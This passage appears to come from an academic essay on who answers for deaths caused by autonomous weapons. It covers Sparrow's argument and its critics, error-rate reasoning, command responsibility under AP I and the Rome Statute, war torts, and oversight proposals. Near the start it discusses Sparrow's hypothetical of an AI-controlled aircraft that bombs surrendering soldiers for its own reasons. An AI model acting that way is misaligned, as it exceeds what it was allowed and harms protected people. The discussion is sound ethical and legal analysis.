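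The philosopher Robert Sparrow turned the problem into a case against using such weapons at all. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft, controlled by an advanced AI, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms and want to surrender. The machine has not malfunctioned or misread the scene. It has reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much or that the bombing would frighten other soldiers. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow asks who should face trial instead, and his argument runs like this:

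1. An army may use a weapon only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers cannot fairly answer for what a truly autonomous weapon does.
3. The commander who sent it cannot either.
4. Nor can the machine.
5. So armies may not use such weapons.

Sparrow bases the first premise on respect. An army that kills people without anyone accepting responsibility treats them like vermin, and the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and why. The premise also matters in practice, because prosecutors can do nothing about war crimes for which nobody is responsible. Sparrow accepts that an occasional accident is nobody's fault, but he objects to weapons that *typically* leave nobody responsible, and he thinks this is part of what is wrong with anti-personnel mines.

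If the programmers warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, the army takes on the responsibility by using it anyway. The more a weapon learns for itself, the more it may do things its programmers neither predicted nor wanted. Sparrow compares blaming the programmers to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

Sparrow concedes that if "autonomous" only means that nobody can fully predict the weapon, the commander who uses it is responsible for its mistakes. An officer who orders a long-range artillery barrage likewise accepts the risk that some shells will land in the wrong place, and is responsible when they do. But Sparrow thinks that when a weapon really chooses its own targets, the commander's orders influence the choice without determining it. Beyond some point, blaming the commander would mean blaming him for a decision he did not control.

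Sparrow thinks that a machine can be held responsible only if it can be punished, and that punishment requires suffering. Destroying the aircraft would mean little to a grieving family unless the aircraft could suffer in a way that mattered morally. If it could, it would be a moral person, and its loss in battle would matter as much as a soldier's, so there would be no point in sending it to war in place of soldiers.

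Sparrow uses child soldiers as a model for what lies between a tool and a fully responsible person. A child sent to assassinate someone may be more likely to kill the right person than a bomb dropped from a great height. Still, the child makes decisions that no adult controls, and is too young to be held responsible for them. Sparrow expects autonomous weapons to have enough independence that no one else can be held responsible for their actions, but not enough to be responsible themselves. An army could declare the commander responsible, but it would risk punishing him unjustly.

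The argument applies to few weapons that exist today. The radar munition, for instance, has no aims of its own, and Sparrow said in 2007 that existing weapons were still comparable to artillery. In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow (2016) even argued that the ethical case for autonomous targeting in some restricted settings was stronger than critics had admitted.

### Objections to Sparrow

The comparison with child soldiers may help Sparrow's opponents more than it helps him. In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) point to Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted children in central Africa and made them fight. They think Kony and the adult lieutenants who helped him are clearly responsible for the killings those children committed.

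Simpson and Müller accept that a child's act can leave nobody fully responsible. In 1993 two ten-year-old boys in Britain murdered a toddler, James Bulger. If the boys' parents could not reasonably have foreseen it, nobody was fully responsible. The case would be different if the parents had armed their sons and sent them out to kill, because it is negligent to give a dangerous task to someone who is not competent to do it. Whoever does so is responsible for the result, as is someone who gives a learner driver the car keys and stays at home.

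A commander who launches an autonomous weapon has sent it out to kill, so in this respect he is closer to Kony than to the parents. The weapon's partial independence therefore does not excuse him. But he is not always to blame, because a commander who tested the weapon thoroughly and used it only where it worked well has not been negligent.

In *The Start Button Problem*, Calderonio (2025) argues that the commander is responsible because he switched the weapon on. He imagines an automated car factory that does nothing until a person presses a button. When a part is missing, the robots improvise a substitute that nobody designed. Calderonio argues that the robots have only carried out what the person started, without deciding anything. Unlike children, who grow up and stop depending on their parents, software always needs someone to activate it. On this view, Sparrow's commander had the control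 and foresight that blame requires, because he could have left the weapon switched off and knew that it might make mistakes when acting without him.

Sparrow never denied that pressing a button makes someone a cause of what follows. But someone who starts a car with a hidden brake defect has also pressed a button, and is not to blame for the crash. Calderonio concedes that it may be too much to hold the factory's operator entirely responsible for a result he could not foresee, and says that the argument may narrow the gap without entirely closing it. It is also unclear whose button press counts. On a warship, a sailor may switch a gun to automatic because the captain ordered it, under rules that an admiral approved. Under the start-button argument, the most natural person to blame is the sailor, who had the least choice. To blame people fairly, we need to ask what each of them knew and could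 have changed.

Another reply is that many people always share responsibility in war. In *The Soldier's Share*, Schieman reads Sparrow as worrying about one share, the responsibility a soldier would have borne for the final decision to kill. Officers and politicians would still bear their shares, but when a machine makes the final decision, nobody seems to bear the soldier's. Schieman agrees that this would be serious if it were true, but argues that the people who authorise and direct the weapon, especially its commander, bear that share too.

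Schieman's main case is a crime committed by human soldiers. Steven Green, an American soldier in Iraq, and several comrades raped and murdered a fourteen-year-old girl, Abeer Qassim Hamzah al-Janabi. Green also shot her parents and her six-year-old sister. The army had waived its rules to enlist him despite his criminal record. Before the murders he told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis, but his superiors left him armed and on duty. Nothing excuses Green, but Schieman thinks his superiors were also to blame, because commanders must judge whether the soldiers they send out can be trusted to kill only legitimate targets. They must make the same judgement about a weapon that cannot recognise what matters morally, and should limit where and when it operates. The US Navy had to do this with Captor, a mine from the 1970s that launched a torpedo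 when it detected what it classified as a Soviet submarine. Like every such system, it made some errors, so the navy was responsible for placing it where it would endanger few civilian ships.

The Green case does not quite prove Schieman's point. The superiors' blame was in addition to Green's and, as Schieman himself says, more or less independent of it. If a machine had done the killing, the superiors would still bear their share of the blame, but nothing in the case shows that they would also bear Green's.

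Schieman has a better argument, that a machine is a tool and so has no share of the blame that could go missing. When a rifle goes off by accident, investigators ask whether the owner, the armourer or the manufacturer was at fault, and nobody blames the rifle. Sparrow's argument needs a machine that decides enough to excuse the commander but too little to be blamed itself. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, an article in the Journal of Applied Philosophy, contends that arguments like Sparrow's rest on an incoherent assumption.

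Schieman answers the charge that all this is unfair to commanders with "so much the worse for fairness", arguing that command has always been a heavy burden. That is a good reason to make officers answer for their weapons, but a poor reason to blame an officer who did nothing wrong.

Even when several people share the blame for a wrongful killing, it can be that none of them made a mistake that seems to match the deaths. Suppose a programmer leaves one kind of tractor out of the training images, a tester skips a night trial and a commander extends a search by an hour, and the three lapses together kill a family. Each person has made a small mistake and can be only slightly to blame. This is possible because blame does not come in a fixed amount that people divide up. For the same reason, three men who push an occupied car off a cliff can each be fully to blame.

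### One hundred attacks

Suppose a commander uses an autonomous weapon 100 times, knowing that it picks the wrong target 2 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent of one another:

Expected wrongful attacks = 100 × 0.02 = 2

Chance of at least one = 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

An autonomous weapon has a 98 per cent chance of hitting a proper target in each attack. On the 37th attack, it destroys a farmer's lorry and kills the farmer. The commander could not have foreseen that this particular attack would go wrong, but he would have been foolish to expect no errors at all.

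Sparrow compares this kind of unpredictability to that of artillery, so even on his account the commander is responsible. It is less obvious what the commander is to blame for. He chose a policy that would probably kill somebody like the farmer, but he did not choose this farmer in particular. Whether he was wrong to choose that policy depends on the alternatives.

If soldiers would have misidentified 5 per cent of the same targets, the weapon prevents three wrongful attacks on average. Simpson and Müller would let the commander use it if it exposes civilians to less risk than an all-human force would, and if that risk is as low as the technology allows. They call the reliability that morality requires a "tolerance level", a term from engineering. If a well-built bridge collapses in a once-in-300-years flood, the deaths may be nobody's fault, because the money for a stronger bridge could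 have done more good elsewhere.

On this view, if the commander met both conditions, he is not to blame for the farmer's death, but he may still owe the family something. Simpson and Müller compare his position to that of a company that sells a malaria drug knowing it will make a few patients hallucinate. Selling the drug can be justified, but the company may owe those patients compensation. In the same way, the commander can owe the farmer's family an honest explanation, and the army can owe them money, even if nobody acted wrongly.

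The commander would be to blame if he had been careless about the risk. Suppose a slower setting would have cut the error rate from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, and he left it off to save a little time. He is then to blame for about one extra wrongful attack, though nobody can say whether the attack on the farmer was the extra one. Or suppose the weapon makes four errors in its first twenty attacks. If the true error rate were 2 per cent, the chance of four or more errors would be below one in a thousand, so the 2 per cent figure is almost certainly wrong for this battlefield. If he keeps using the weapon anyway, he is to blame for the wrongful attacks that follow.

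The commander also needs a good reason to believe the 2 per cent error rate. If it comes from 100 trials with two errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 7 per cent, even if the trials closely resembled the battlefield. Matthias's argument keeps some force here, because if the weapon goes on learning, or the enemy keeps changing its camouflage, there may be no reliable rate for a commander to accept. But using the weapon near civilians would then be reckless, and recklessness is a reason for blame.

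The case of the careful commander involves a real gap in responsibility, because nobody deserves blame for the farmer's death. Simpson and Müller think the gap is tolerable, both because fewer people die and because of how the risk is shared. They use an example from the philosopher James Lenman, in which 20 million people each have a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so 40 deaths are expected. One policy would halve everybody's risk, reducing the expected deaths to 20. Another would reduce them to 11 by nearly removing the risk for 19 million people and making it five times higher for the remaining million. The second policy saves more lives, but the million can object that they are put in more danger to make other people safer. If an autonomous weapon lowers the risk for every civilian, no civilian can make that objection, even if the soldiers it replaces gain much more.

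Average figures can hide this complaint. Most of the weapon's errors might fall on farmers with long tools, whose risk could go up while everyone else's went down. A lower error rate can also mean more wrongful attacks if the army attacks more often. An army that would have made 30 attacks with soldiers, at a 5 per cent error rate, could expect 1.5 wrongful ones. If a cheap weapon leads it to make 100 attacks at 2 per cent, it should expect two. Simpson and Müller acknowledge that such weapons may make it too easy to go to war, and they do not claim to have shown that using them is right all things considered.

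The example shows that Sparrow's first premise is ambiguous. On a strong reading, an army may use a weapon only if somebody is at fault for every wrongful killing it causes. That would rule out artillery too, because a careful gunner's shells sometimes go astray. On a weaker reading, it is enough that somebody made the decision, can explain it and has to answer for it. The careful commander meets this requirement, and the relatives can learn who accepted the risk and why, which is most of what Sparrow said they were owed. The weaker reading is more plausible, and it does not rule out autonomous weapons.

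### Four gaps and a crumple zone

"Responsibility" can mean several things, and *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) distinguishes four ways it can be lacking. The last column of this table applies these distinctions to the farmer's death.

| Gap | Who is missing | How it could open here |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | Everyone took proper care and the farmer died anyway |
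| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain their part to the people affected | The commander cannot say why the weapon took the lorry for a target |
| Public accountability | Officials who explain themselves to the public | The army keeps the error rate and the inquiry secret |
| Active responsibility | People who see preventing harm as their job | The programmers leave civilian safety to the army, and the army leaves it to the programmers |

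Matthias was concerned with culpability. When everyone has been careful, the culpability gap may be the least worrying of the four, since it would be strange to wish that someone had behaved worse so that there was someone to blame. The other three can arise without a machine that learns, and armies can do more about them. The Pentagon's delay in releasing its Minab inquiry is a failure of public accountability. Punishing one officer would not fix it, because the public would still not know how many errors the armed forces are prepared to accept. Requiring a named officer to sign for the weapon's error rate, area and time limit before its first use would help with active responsibility, since that officer would have a reason to ask awkward questions early.

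An organisation can also deal with a gap by blaming the wrong person. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the human operator nearest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for a failure, which protects the system's reputation. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots made serious mistakes, but they had to take over from the automation in a confusing emergency, and relying on it had left them little practice at flying by hand.

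Suppose a sergeant supervises twelve drones and has three seconds to veto each attack. If one of them hits an ambulance, it will be on record that a person could have stopped it and did not. Lavender's reviewers were in a similar position if the Israeli officers' account is right. Sparrow asked whether fighter pilots who rely on software to tell friend from foe are still responsible for an attack when the software is wrong. A fair inquiry would ask how much time, information and power the sergeant had, and who decided that this was enough. If a general chose the number of drones and the time limit, the general deserves most of the blame.

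### The accountability horizon

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, claim to prove that, beyond a certain level of machine autonomy, nobody can divide responsibility fairly among individuals. They set four requirements for a fair division:

- Only those whose actions affected the outcome receive a share.
- Nobody's share is larger than the probability with which they could have foreseen the outcome.
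- At least one share is large enough to matter.
- The shares add up to 100 per cent.

The theorem is about loops in which people and machines keep responding to each other. For example, an officer approves targets, a drone attacks them and reports what it saw, and software uses the reports to revise the list the officer sees next. Each machine has an autonomy score between 0 and 1, calculated by multiplying how often it acts outside what its human supervisor would approve by how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. Let *a* be the lowest score of any machine in the loop, and *n* the number of people and machines in it.

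Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that some outcomes depend on the loop as a whole, and that no member can foresee these with a probability above 1 − *a*. Since no share may exceed foresight, the shares add up to at most

*n* × (1 − *a*)

The members' shares of responsibility are supposed to add up to 1, but they can't if the level of autonomy, *a*, is above the accountability horizon of 1 − 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of members. With an officer, a drone and a piece of software, *n* is 3 and the horizon is about 0.67. If *a* is 0.7, each member can bear at most 0.3 of the responsibility. The total is then at most 0.9, so at least 0.1 is assigned to no one. Extra audits will not help unless they make the machines less autonomous.

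Few weapons that an army would want could exceed this limit. The score cannot be higher than either of its two inputs, so a machine that scores above 0.67 acts outside what its supervisor would approve more than two-thirds of the time. If the weapon in the farmer's case attacks what its commander would have chosen except when it errs, it scores at most 0.02. The theorem also does not apply to systems that run in one direction, however autonomous they are. One example is a munition that receives one order and has no data link, a kind of weapon that worries many critics. Loops are common elsewhere in a military hierarchy, because orders pass down and reports pass up. Tibebu and Shemtaga ran their calculations on 3,000 computer-generated systems, but they say that this checks the model's consistency, not whether it describes real organisations.

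Their requirements are also open to dispute. If someone loads one chamber of a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, fires at a stranger and kills him, the rule about foresight makes the shooter at most one-sixth responsible, which is absurd. The same rule limits the commander's share of responsibility for the farmer's death to 2 per cent, but allows him up to 87 per cent of the responsibility for the campaign's including at least one wrongful attack. The rule that shares must add up to 100 per cent wrongly treats blame as a fixed amount.

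The theorem lets machines carry shares of responsibility. If Sparrow is right that machines cannot answer for anything, only the people's shares count, and the theorem is too optimistic for an army in this respect. In a loop with one officer and an *a* of 0.3, well below the horizon, the officer could carry at most 70 per cent of the responsibility, and the drone and the software would carry the rest.

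Military hierarchies avoid the impossibility by deliberately breaking the rule about foresight. When a commander takes command, he accepts responsibility for what his unit does, including things he did not foresee. This is reasonably fair if he can test a weapon, restrict it or refuse to use it. But an officer who must use whatever weapon headquarters sends him, at whatever error rate headquarters has accepted, would take the blame for failures he had little power to prevent. Tibebu and Shemtaga also propose that groups should carry responsibility jointly where individuals cannot.

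## When the law can hold a commander or a state liable

A prosecutor in the case of the farmer's death would probably start with the commander, and could charge him either as the superior of whoever committed a crime or for his own act of launching the weapon. Lawyers developed both kinds of liability for armies of people, and the first fits an autonomous weapon badly.

### Liability for a subordinate's crime

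The legal doctrine of command responsibility makes superiors liable for subordinates' crimes that they failed to prevent or punish. It is meant for commanders who ignore atrocities they did not order. In 1945 an American military commission sentenced General Tomoyuki Yamashita to death because his troops had murdered civilians across the Philippines, although no direct evidence linked him to the killings. Later courts have refused to apply the doctrine that broadly.

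Two treaties contain the modern rule. One is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, in Article 86. The other is the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, in Article 28, headed *Responsibility of commanders and other superiors*. Under both, a prosecutor has to prove roughly four things:

1. Someone below the accused committed a crime.
2. The accused had effective control over that person, meaning a real ability to prevent or punish what he did.
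3. The accused knew of the crime, or had the legal equivalent of knowledge.
4. The accused did not take the measures within his power to prevent or punish it.

Article 87 of the protocol sets out the duties behind this rule. According to the ICRC's summary, commanders must prevent grave breaches by their subordinates and, where necessary, suppress and report them.

The doctrine still covers many ways people could misuse autonomous weapons. If a lieutenant sends a drone over a market to terrorise a town, and his colonel finds out and does nothing, a prosecutor can prove all four elements against the colonel, even though the drone selected the targets itself.

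In the farmer's case, however, nobody below the commander committed a crime. The prosecutor would have to argue that the weapon was the subordinate, and that argument would fail at the first element. A war crime requires a guilty mind, which a machine does not have, and the International Criminal Court can try only human beings.

Whether a commander has effective control over an autonomous weapon is less clear. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which developed much of this doctrine, held that formal authority is not enough if a superior cannot in practice prevent or punish crimes. A commander can confine a drone to one valley, or switch it off, more reliably than he can restrain an angry soldier. But he cannot stop a weapon that fires before anyone can react, and he cannot punish it. Armies punish soldiers partly because letting one crime pass encourages the next, but with software,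 a repair would prevent further violations better than a court martial.

The knowledge requirement causes the most disagreement. A superior meets it under Article 86 if he had information which should have enabled him to conclude that a subordinate was committing or about to commit a breach. A military commander meets it under Article 28 if he "should have known". The ICRC treats both as forms of constructive knowledge. But the Yugoslavia tribunal's judges rejected a negligence standard in the 2004 appeal of the Bosnian Croat commander Tihomir Blaškić, which *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) cites. They held that a superior must have information that puts him on notice of offences, and that "knowledge of any kind of risk, however low, does not suffice".

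A tested error rate of 2 per cent looks like that kind of low risk. The International Criminal Court might be stricter with the commander, because the drafters of Article 28 deliberately chose broader wording. Even so, the prosecutor would have to show that the commander should have known a crime was about to happen, and a 2 per cent chance of a mistake in each attack falls well short of showing that. Article 28(b) makes it harder to hold civilian superiors liable, such as a defence minister who approved the weapon, because they must have known about the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them.

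Human offenders also tend to show warning signs, as Steven Green did to his superiors in Iraq. A drone that is about to mistake a farmer's lorry for a military vehicle shows none. After the first mistake, though, its commander may have better warning of the next one than a commander of soldiers would. Every copy of the same software probably has the same fault, whereas one soldier's crime is weak evidence about what the next soldier will do.

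Commanders are hard to convict even when all their subordinates are human. In 2016 the International Criminal Court convicted the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba, its first conviction for command responsibility, but its appeal judges overturned the verdict two years later. They found, among other things, that the trial judges had not properly considered the limits on what a distant commander could do.

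### Liability for launching the weapon

The prosecutor's other option is to treat the weapon as a tool. On that view, the commander helped to cause the farmer's death by launching it. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) points out that causing a death is not enough for legal responsibility. The prosecutor must also prove intent, knowledge or recklessness, which is difficult when the machine behaved unpredictably.

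Someone who programs a weapon to attack civilians is clearly guilty of a war crime, and so is a commander who sends an autonomous weapon into a crowded city knowing that it cannot tell soldiers from civilians. It is less clear whether a commander is guilty if he launches a weapon knowing that it selects the wrong target in 2 per cent of attacks.

| Mental state | What the prosecutor must prove | The commander who knew the error rate |
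|---|---|---|
| Intent | He meant to attack civilians | Not guilty |
| Knowledge | He was aware that the prohibited result would follow in the ordinary course of events | Not guilty for a single attack, and probably not for a long campaign |
| Recklessness | He saw the risk and took it without good reason | Depends on where he used the weapon and what else he could have done |
| Negligence | A competent commander would have seen or avoided the risk | Guilty only if he fell below that standard, and then rarely of a war crime |

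By default, the Rome Statute requires intent and knowledge, which can include awareness that a result will occur "in the ordinary course of events". Judges at the International Criminal Court have read that phrase to mean that the result is virtually certain. With a 2 per cent error rate, a single attack is very unlikely to be wrongful. Over 500 attacks, the chance of at least one wrongful attack is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰⁰, or more than 99.99 per cent, if the errors are independent. This seems to make the commander guilty simply because he fought for longer.

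Killing a civilian by mistake is not in itself a war crime. The relevant crimes in the Rome Statute are intentionally directing an attack at civilians and launching an attack knowing that the incidental harm will be clearly excessive. A commander who is certain that some of his attacks will go wrong has committed neither, unless the expected harm is clearly excessive compared with the military advantage. If that certainty were enough for guilt, any artillery officer who fired enough shells would be a war criminal. Even with statistics on how often attacks go wrong, a court must still weigh lives against military advantage, as the commander had to.

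Under Additional Protocol I, the most serious breaches must be "wilful". The standard commentary on the protocol includes recklessness in this term and describes it as accepting the possibility of a result without being certain of it. Read literally, that description covers anyone who uses a weapon with a known error rate. Many national legal systems therefore add that the risk must have been unjustified. Under that test, a commander who sends an autonomous weapon against a tank column on an empty road is not reckless, but he probably is if he sends the same weapon, with the same error rate, down a road full of market traffic when he could have used a helicopter crew.

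A commander who never opened the test report and honestly believed the weapon made no mistakes may be harder to convict than one who read it carefully. The first commander did not consciously take a risk, so he was negligent at most. This gives officers a reason to stay ignorant, which is the best argument for making negligence a crime in such cases.

In 1921 a German court in Leipzig convicted a captain of causing death through negligence after he passed on what he wrongly believed was an order to kill enemy wounded. Today the usual view is that ordinary negligence is not a war crime, though an army can discipline an officer for it. The law professor Geoffrey Corn has suggested extending responsibility to the officials who buy a weapon and should have foreseen its failures, under the name "procurement responsibility".

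Crootof (2015), in *War Torts*, warns that legal patches of this kind could undermine the law they are meant to strengthen. A war-crimes conviction carries a heavy stigma because it marks people who chose to do something terrible or knowingly accepted it. A colonel who misread a table of test results does not belong in that group. Some scholars already make a similar complaint about Article 28, under which a negligent commander can share liability for crimes that others committed intentionally. The objection is a persuasive reason not to call such a colonel a war criminal, but it is no reason to spare him a lesser charge under his own country's law.

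If the commander tested the weapon, chose a suitable place and kept checking, he is not guilty of the farmer's death under any version of these rules. Human Rights Watch (2015) opposes these weapons partly because there is no guarantee that anyone will be held personally accountable in such cases. Others think a commander who did nothing wrong should be acquitted.

### Designing weapons around the commander's duties

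In the 2021 article *Command Responsibility*, Miller, a US Army lawyer, asks what commanders need from a weapon to carry out their existing duties, rather than whether a machine can be a subordinate. He would define meaningful human control as whatever meets those needs. In his view, commanders must be able to understand what the weapon can and cannot do, and explain it to their forces. They must also be able to limit at least where and when it operates, and someone must be able to find out why it did something unexpected.

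Miller applies this to an imaginary tank-hunting weapon that misidentifies civilian objects slightly more often than a person would. Its commander could confine it to roads far from towns, at hours with little traffic, and set up roadblocks to keep civilians out. Helicopter crews would deal with tanks in the towns. To use the weapon closer to towns, the commander might need to mark hospitals and crowded districts as no-fire areas, or have a person supervise it. If the enemy could jam the link to the supervisor, the commander would have to decide beforehand whether the weapon should stop attacking when it lost contact.

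When the weapon makes a mistake despite all this, the commander must report it, and a higher headquarters would probably have to investigate. If headquarters gave him false figures for the weapon's reliability, blame could move up the chain of command. Miller accepts that nobody may be liable for an unforeseeable error, as when a guided bomb goes astray because of an unexpected fault. But he thinks this excuse works only once, because a commander who does nothing and keeps using the weapon can hardly call the second accident unforeseeable.

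Whether earlier accidents put a commander on notice depends heavily on what counts as the same accident. Suppose the weapon attacks a lorry carrying pipes, then a combine harvester, then a fire engine. The commander was on notice after the lorry if investigators treat all three as failures to recognise civilian vehicles, but not if they treat them as three different faults. There is no settled rule for choosing between the two, and every software update makes it easier to argue that the old fault has gone and the new one is unrelated. If the weapon has a known error rate, repetition may prove even less, because a few errors are expected.

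A more serious objection is that liability under Article 28 still requires someone to have committed a crime. Miller argues that a commander who fails to investigate a malfunction could be criminally liable, but a malfunction is not a crime he could have punished. A prosecutor would do better to charge him with recklessness for the next launch, using the earlier accidents as evidence of what he knew. Miller's three requirements are sensible rules for designing and using weapons, and they would make that charge easier to prove, but Article 28 would still require a guilty subordinate.

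Miller's third requirement may be the hardest to meet, since nobody can yet reliably explain why a neural network made a particular choice. He acknowledges this problem and writes that without an explanation, commanders would probably have to restrict the weapon severely or stop using it. Many armies would instead be tempted to fix what they could and keep using the weapon.

### Making the state pay

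A state can be held responsible for violating the law of war without proof of a guilty mind. The ICRC explains that international law has traditionally treated such violations as committed by states. Under the UN's articles on state responsibility, the conduct of a state's organs, including its armed forces, counts as the state's own. Malik and colleagues note that this makes it irrelevant who or what carried out the attack, so a government cannot avoid responsibility by blaming the software.

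The state is liable only if it broke a rule. If the army took every feasible precaution and the weapon attacked the farmer by mistake, there may have been no violation, and then the state owes his family nothing. In a later article also called *War Torts*, Crootof (2022) calls this a built-in accountability gap, because nobody is liable for lawful but unintended harm, however many civilians suffer it. American forces have made condolence payments to families in Iraq and Afghanistan as a gesture, but the families had no legal right to them.

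The remedy in Crootof's 2015 article is based on tort law, which lets people claim compensation for injuries. Courts developed modern tort law during the Industrial Revolution, when factories and railways injured people without anyone intending it. Crootof thinks autonomous weapons could similarly lead states to recognise "war torts". The state would pay for the harm its weapon caused, and the family would not have to prove that any individual was at fault.

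A rule that made armies pay compensation for each wrongful attack would also give them a financial reason to buy more accurate equipment. An army that expected to make 1,000 attacks with a 2 per cent error rate, and had to pay $250,000 for each wrongful one, would expect to pay $5 million for 20 wrongful attacks. A better sensor that cost $2 million and halved the errors would save the army $2.5 million in compensation, more than the sensor's price. Today the army could buy the sensor out of concern for civilians, but it would save nothing on compensation.

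A rule that covered only autonomous weapons could backfire. If soldiers got 5 per cent of the same 1,000 attacks wrong, the army would owe nothing for those 50 wrongful attacks. It would then have a financial reason to use soldiers, even though this would put more civilians in danger. The 2022 article avoids this distortion by covering harm to civilians in war generally. This broader scope also makes the proposal much more expensive for states, since they would owe money for a great deal of harm that they can lawfully cause today without paying.

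Human Rights Watch argues that money cannot replace personal punishment. It says punishing offenders deters others, shows victims that a guilty party has been condemned, and keeps people from blaming a whole nation. Compensation comes from taxpayers, and a rich government might treat it as the price of a cheap weapon. This objection is strong when somebody was reckless, but courts can then punish the officer and also make his state pay. When everyone was careful, there is no guilty party to condemn, so compensation may be the only remedy.

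The greater difficulty is getting states to accept war torts, which would need a treaty, a body to hear claims and governments willing to pay people on the enemy's side. Governments are unlikely to agree to pay for honest mistakes when they have protected themselves even against claims for massacres. Victims can rarely sue a foreign state in their own courts over what its armed forces did in war. The International Court of Justice upheld that immunity in 2012, when it ruled that Italian courts could not hear claims against Germany for Nazi crimes.

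### Records of what the commander knew

Most of the standards in the table depend on what the commander knew, so evidence of that knowledge can decide a case. Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, argues that software could make commanders easier to hold accountable because it can record what information they had and which options they rejected. People's memories of a battle are far less complete. Filler recommends tamper-resistant logs that link every death to a person who authorised the attack.

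Suppose a log records a warning at 18:40 that the weapon's error rate rises from 2 to 9 per cent at dusk. If the log shows that the commander opened the warning and launched at 19:00, the prosecutor has strong evidence that he knowingly took the higher risk. If it shows that a staff officer closed the warning and never passed it on, investigators would turn to that officer.

Filler distinguishes being able to trace a decision from holding someone accountable for it. An army with a perfect log may still take no action, and it can act without proving a crime. When a US Navy ship collides with another through negligence, its captain may lose command even if she was asleep at the time, because she is responsible for how well the crew works without her. An army could remove an officer on the same principle after a drone's mistake, well before a prosecutor could prove recklessness.

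The main weakness of records is that the army under investigation owns them. It can classify them, release them selectively or withhold them until people stop asking. Officers who know that every warning will be on file may also arrange to receive fewer warnings, or may collect approvals that make a bad decision look properly authorised. Storing a copy with a body outside the chain of command would make it harder for the army to hide the records, but would not stop officers from avoiding warnings in the first place.

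### Telling the legislature

A parliamentary committee could hold such a record. Malik and colleagues propose that governments notify a legislative oversight committee within 72 hours of authorising an autonomous system for offensive cyber operations that might affect civilian infrastructure. The notice would describe the targets and the foreseeable side effects, and confirm that someone had assessed proportionality. Members could question the reviewing staff in closed session, on the theory that staff who could easily write a false summary would struggle to defend it under repeated questioning. The committee would then publish a redacted finding, which would not affect anyone's criminal liability.

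Malik and colleagues examined oversight bodies in six democracies and concluded that at most one could legally receive such a notice now. Britain's intelligence committee may examine a particular operation only if it and the prime minister agree that the operation is not part of anything ongoing. Australian law bars reviews of particular operations. The exception is the American intelligence committees, which would hear only of operations run under intelligence authority, not military command. Malik and colleagues made these classifications themselves. Three runs of a language model produced the same number of qualifying bodies but matched their detailed scores only 53 per cent of the time.

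American rules for reporting military operations to Congress are uneven. According to Malik and colleagues, the Pentagon must notify Congress within 48 hours of a sensitive lethal or capture operation against specific individuals, but it briefs Congress on offensive cyber operations quarterly. An autonomous weapon that searches for a type of vehicle has no named target, so its strikes might also fall outside the 48-hour rule.

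The proposal concerns cyber weapons and would need some changes to cover armed drones. A committee could not review 1,000 notices on the first day of a war. It could probably handle a notice for each authorisation, such as an order that lets one type of drone attack ammunition trains in a district. Notice after 72 hours would come too late to stop the first attack, but the committee could still question the policy before many more took place.

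Governments might evade the duty by never triggering it. In the basic version, the duty starts when the government has formally established who commanded the deployment, so a government that doesn't want to report can leave that undecided. Malik and colleagues recognise this problem and would attach the duty to the authorisation instead. Even then, an official could describe the weapon as semi-autonomous, as the American directive sometimes allows, and conclude that there is nothing to report.

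### What is in force

War torts, the 72-hour notice and Miller's definition of control are still proposals. Additional Protocol I and the Rome Statute are in force, but only among the states that have joined them. The United States and Israel have joined neither, and Russia and China have joined only the protocol. National law fills some of the gaps. An older count by the Case Matrix Network, from when the International Criminal Court had 123 members, found that at least 16 states had put all or many of Article 28(a)'s requirements for commanders into their own law, and at least 50 more had some provision for punishing commanders.

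No court appears to have ruled yet on an attack by an autonomous weapon. The Russian drone that hit the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia could produce an early case, since Ukraine joined the International Criminal Court in 2025 and the court can try foreigners for crimes on its members' territory. If the Ukrainian account is right, people sent an experimental weapon to a petrol station in a city. Unless the station was fuelling military vehicles, a prosecutor could argue that they meant to attack a civilian site, and the software's choice of the propane tanks would hardly matter. The court could then convict them without deciding who is liable when an autonomous weapon hits something nobody meant to attack, but it would first have to identify them and get them out of Russia.

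## Whether targeting should rest with people trained in ethics

Courts can punish a commander for taking reckless risks, but the threat of a trial does little to help a careful commander choose among lawful attacks. The argument's fifth step is that whoever makes that choice needs competence in ethics, which takes training. The weak version of this claim is that everyone who authorises lethal force should have some training in ethics. The strong version is that the decision should belong to specialists in ethics, even if they have never commanded a unit.

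Coffey (2021), a US Army lieutenant colonel, defends something close to the weak claim in *Ethics*, a paper he wrote at the Naval War College. The National Security Commission on AI had told Congress and the president that autonomous weapons can comply with the law of war if they are properly designed and tested and a human commander or operator authorises their use. Coffey observes that the commission's 747-page report has little on what counts as authorisation or proper design. He thinks ethics can fill the gap, partly as a way to "appoint and empower human authorizers and users". In his view, tactical leaders, who would authorise the weapons locally, should know when to trust the machine and when to overrule it. He also thinks developers should look for bias in the machine's data, and personnel staff should favour technical candidates who understand the ethical risks.

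Coffey therefore adds selection to training, but he does not leave the decision to specialists. He compares ethics to literacy, which everyone needs, and thinks it should no longer be left to lawyers and clergy. Selection is harder to put into practice than training, because a personnel office needs a way to measure people's grasp of ethics before it can promote them for it.

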